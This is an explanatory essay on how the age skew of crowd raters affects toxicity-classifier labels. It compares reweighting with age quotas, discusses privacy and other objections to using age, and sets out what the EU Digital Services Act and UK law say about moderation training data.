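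In Kumar and colleagues' pool, 3% of raters were 65 or over, compared with about a fifth of US adults. Weighting the pool to match the population gives each older rater a weight of 0.20 / 0.03 = 6.7 and each younger one a weight of 0.80 / 0.97 = 0.82, so an older person's rating counts about eight times as much as a younger person's.

The average now leans heavily on a few people, which makes it less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

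effective n = (Σw)² / Σw² = n / (P₁²/S₁ + P₂²/S₂).

Here the sum in brackets is 0.20²/0.03 + 0.80²/0.97 = 1.33 + 0.66 = 1.99, so 1,000 reweighted raters provide about as much information as 500 raters recruited in the right proportions. The table compares the options at the $2.60 per person that Pei and Jurgens paid for a 13-minute task.

| Method | Raters | Over-65s | Effective sample | Payments to raters |
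|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pool, reweighted | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | $2,600 |
| Quotas by age | 500 | 100 | 500 | $1,300 |
| Quotas by age | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | $2,600 |

For a new dataset, quotas are the better choice unless older people are very expensive to find. The smaller quota sample saves $1,300 and contains 100 over-65s, so it remains cheaper if recruiting each one costs less than about $13 extra. It also has over three times as many older people as the reweighted pool, so any separate estimate for them is far more precise. But recruiting may be slow. If only 3% of a platform's workers are over 65, finding 100 of them means reaching more than 3,000 people.

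Reweighting an existing dataset by rater age requires no new ratings and only a little computing, but it reduces precision. It is possible only if the dataset includes the raters' ages.

### When reweighting works

Weighting can distort labels when a dataset has only five raters per comment. If the raters come at random from a pool with 3% over-65s, 86% of comments will have no older rater, and weighting can't make up for that. Most of the rest will have one, who would decide the label alone in a weighted majority vote because their weight of 6.7 exceeds the other four raters' combined 3.3.

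Eckman and colleagues avoid this by not taking a vote. They keep every rating as a separate training example and duplicate the ratings from the underrepresented group. With the weights above, each rating from someone over 65 would appear eight times and every other rating once. The classifier then learns from older people's ratings across the whole dataset and can apply what it learns to comments that no older person rated.

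They tested the method on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, half of them strict (more likely to see offence) and half lenient (less likely). In the unbalanced version, each tweet had six ratings from lenient annotators and three from strict ones. A classifier trained on these ratings gave scores that diverged from the share of the population who would take offence, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Duplicating the three strict ratings brought the error back to about the level of a balanced pool. F1 hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed both the error and the improvement.

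The results for hate speech were weaker. Only 16.7% of the tweets had that label, and copying ratings didn't improve the scores overall, though it seemed to help on tweets that divided the annotators. The simulation was also a much easier case than a real age skew. The smaller group made up a third of the pool instead of 3%, so by the formula above its weights would reduce the effective sample by only about a tenth. And simulated annotators differed only because of group membership, whereas age explains very little of why real annotators differ.

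Whether reweighting is worthwhile depends on the size of the age gap. If over-65s differ from everyone else by d, the average without reweighting is off by (0.20 − 0.03)d = 0.17d. Reweighting removes this shift but doubles the variance. When opinion is near an even split, reweighting reduces the overall error only if there are more than about 8.6/d² raters. That is about 215 raters for a gap of 20 percentage points and about 3,400 for a gap of five points.

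The age gap that Kumar and colleagues found is smaller than that. If people aged 35–44 flag 30% of comments, their results imply that over-65s flag about three percentage points fewer than the rest of the pool. Raising over-65s from 3% to 20% of the pool would change the share of comments flagged by about half a percentage point. Reweighting that dataset for age would be harmless in training but would rarely change a decision.

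Eckman and colleagues also point out that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen traits are related to the ratings. If older crowd workers are unusually tolerant of abuse, counting each of them seven times increases the error.

### Objections to using age at all

One objection to grouping annotators by age is that it treats people as mere examples of their generation. Suvarna and colleagues give a version of this warning about their own data, noting that a group's average hides the range of views within it. This is a good objection to asking a language model to imagine a typical 70-year-old, or to showing users different content because of their age. It is weaker against weights and quotas, which use each person's actual answers and don't require a theory of how older people think. But a weight of seven makes a few individuals represent millions, which is another reason to prefer quotas.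 Where a platform can let users set their own filters, it doesn't need age groups for filtering, since personal thresholds fit people better than group ones.

Privacy is a more practical worry. Annotators may not want to give personal details, and Eckman and colleagues note that some give false ones. Publishing weights without ages doesn't keep ages private, because in the example above a weight of 6.7 shows that an annotator is over 65. Combinations of traits are riskier because they can single out one person, as they do for some of POPQUORN's raters. Dataset builders can reduce the risk by recording broad age bands, keeping other traits in a separate file and giving that file only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. A broad age band is also less sensitive than religion or sexuality, which a project would need to record to adjust for the largest differences.

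The most serious objection is that age matters too little to deserve the effort. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, religion, LGBTQ+ identity and having been a target of abuse all made more difference. A reasonable reply is that the effect on labels depends on the gap between age groups' ratings multiplied by the age skew of the pool, and crowd pools are badly skewed. Good population figures for age also exist in nearly every country. These points justify including age among several weighting variables, which the method allows, but not balancing a pool by age alone and calling it representative. Most projects that could afford to fix only one thing would gain more from recruiting people who have been targets of abuse.

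### What the law requires

European and British law covers moderation systems in some detail but is mostly silent about the people who label their training data. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU in 2022, comes closest. Its main provisions on automated moderation are these:

| Article | Duty | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain moderation tools, including algorithms and human review, in the terms of service; apply the rules with regard to users' fundamental rights | All intermediary services |
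| 15 | Report each year on automated moderation, with indicators of accuracy and possible error rates | All but small companies |
| 17 | Give users reasons for a removal and disclose any automated detection or decision | Hosting services |
| 28 | Protect minors' privacy, safety and security | Platforms open to minors, except small ones |
| 34–35 | Assess and reduce risks, including risks to non-discrimination and children's rights | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
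| 42 | Report moderators' qualifications and language skills, and give accuracy separately for each language | The same very large platforms |

The European Commission has required a standard format for transparency reports since July 2025. These reports include the accuracy of a platform's moderation in languages such as Polish or Portuguese, but the articles above don't require separate figures by the age of the user or target. Platforms must describe the qualifications, training and languages of their moderation staff, but not their ages. This duty may not cover annotators at all, since crowd workers who label a dataset aren't obviously part of a platform's moderation staff.

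Regulators could still ask about training data. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose without creating duties of their own, mention it among the things authorities may need to see when they check a very large platform. Another recital encourages these platforms to consult affected groups about risks, for example through surveys and focus groups. A platform that asked teenagers and pensioners to relabel a sample of comments would be following that advice closely. Because the risk assessment has to cover both moderation systems and discrimination, a known age gap in wrongful removals would seem to belong in it.

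The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* deals with age much more directly, but only the ages of children who use a service. Services that children are likely to use must assess how much harmful content children encounter, counting child users by age group and considering each group separately. They must then take proportionate measures to protect those groups, which can include content moderation, and describe any proactive detection technology in their terms of service. The sections that set out these duties don't mention who labels that technology's training data. This omission could weaken the assessments. If a service measures 13-year-olds' exposure to bullying with a classifier trained on labels from adults who didn't know the slang, the measured risk will be too low.

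British law on age discrimination leaves the same group out. Part 3 of the *Equality Act 2010*, which covers services, doesn't protect people under 18 from age discrimination, and the Act's official notes confirm that this was deliberate. If a filter keeps removing a 15-year-old's harmless jokes, the 15-year-old therefore has no claim for age discrimination under that Part.

Adults have some protection. Local Government Lawyer's *Ban on age discrimination in provision of services comes into force* describes a ban on unjustifiable practices, with some exceptions. A platform that deliberately used a stricter threshold for users over 65 would be an obvious candidate for a challenge. A classifier that happened to remove more of their comments would be harder to challenge, and the platform could argue that it had good reasons for using it. An adult bringing such a claim would first need evidence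 of the difference in removal rates, which the platform has no specific duty under Part 3 to collect.

Age quotas for annotators might raise a separate legal question. Discrimination at work is covered by a different part of the Act, not Part 3, and choosing paid annotators by age looks more like hiring than like providing a service. A dataset builder in the UK should get legal advice before turning away younger applicants, even when the aim is to hear from older ones.
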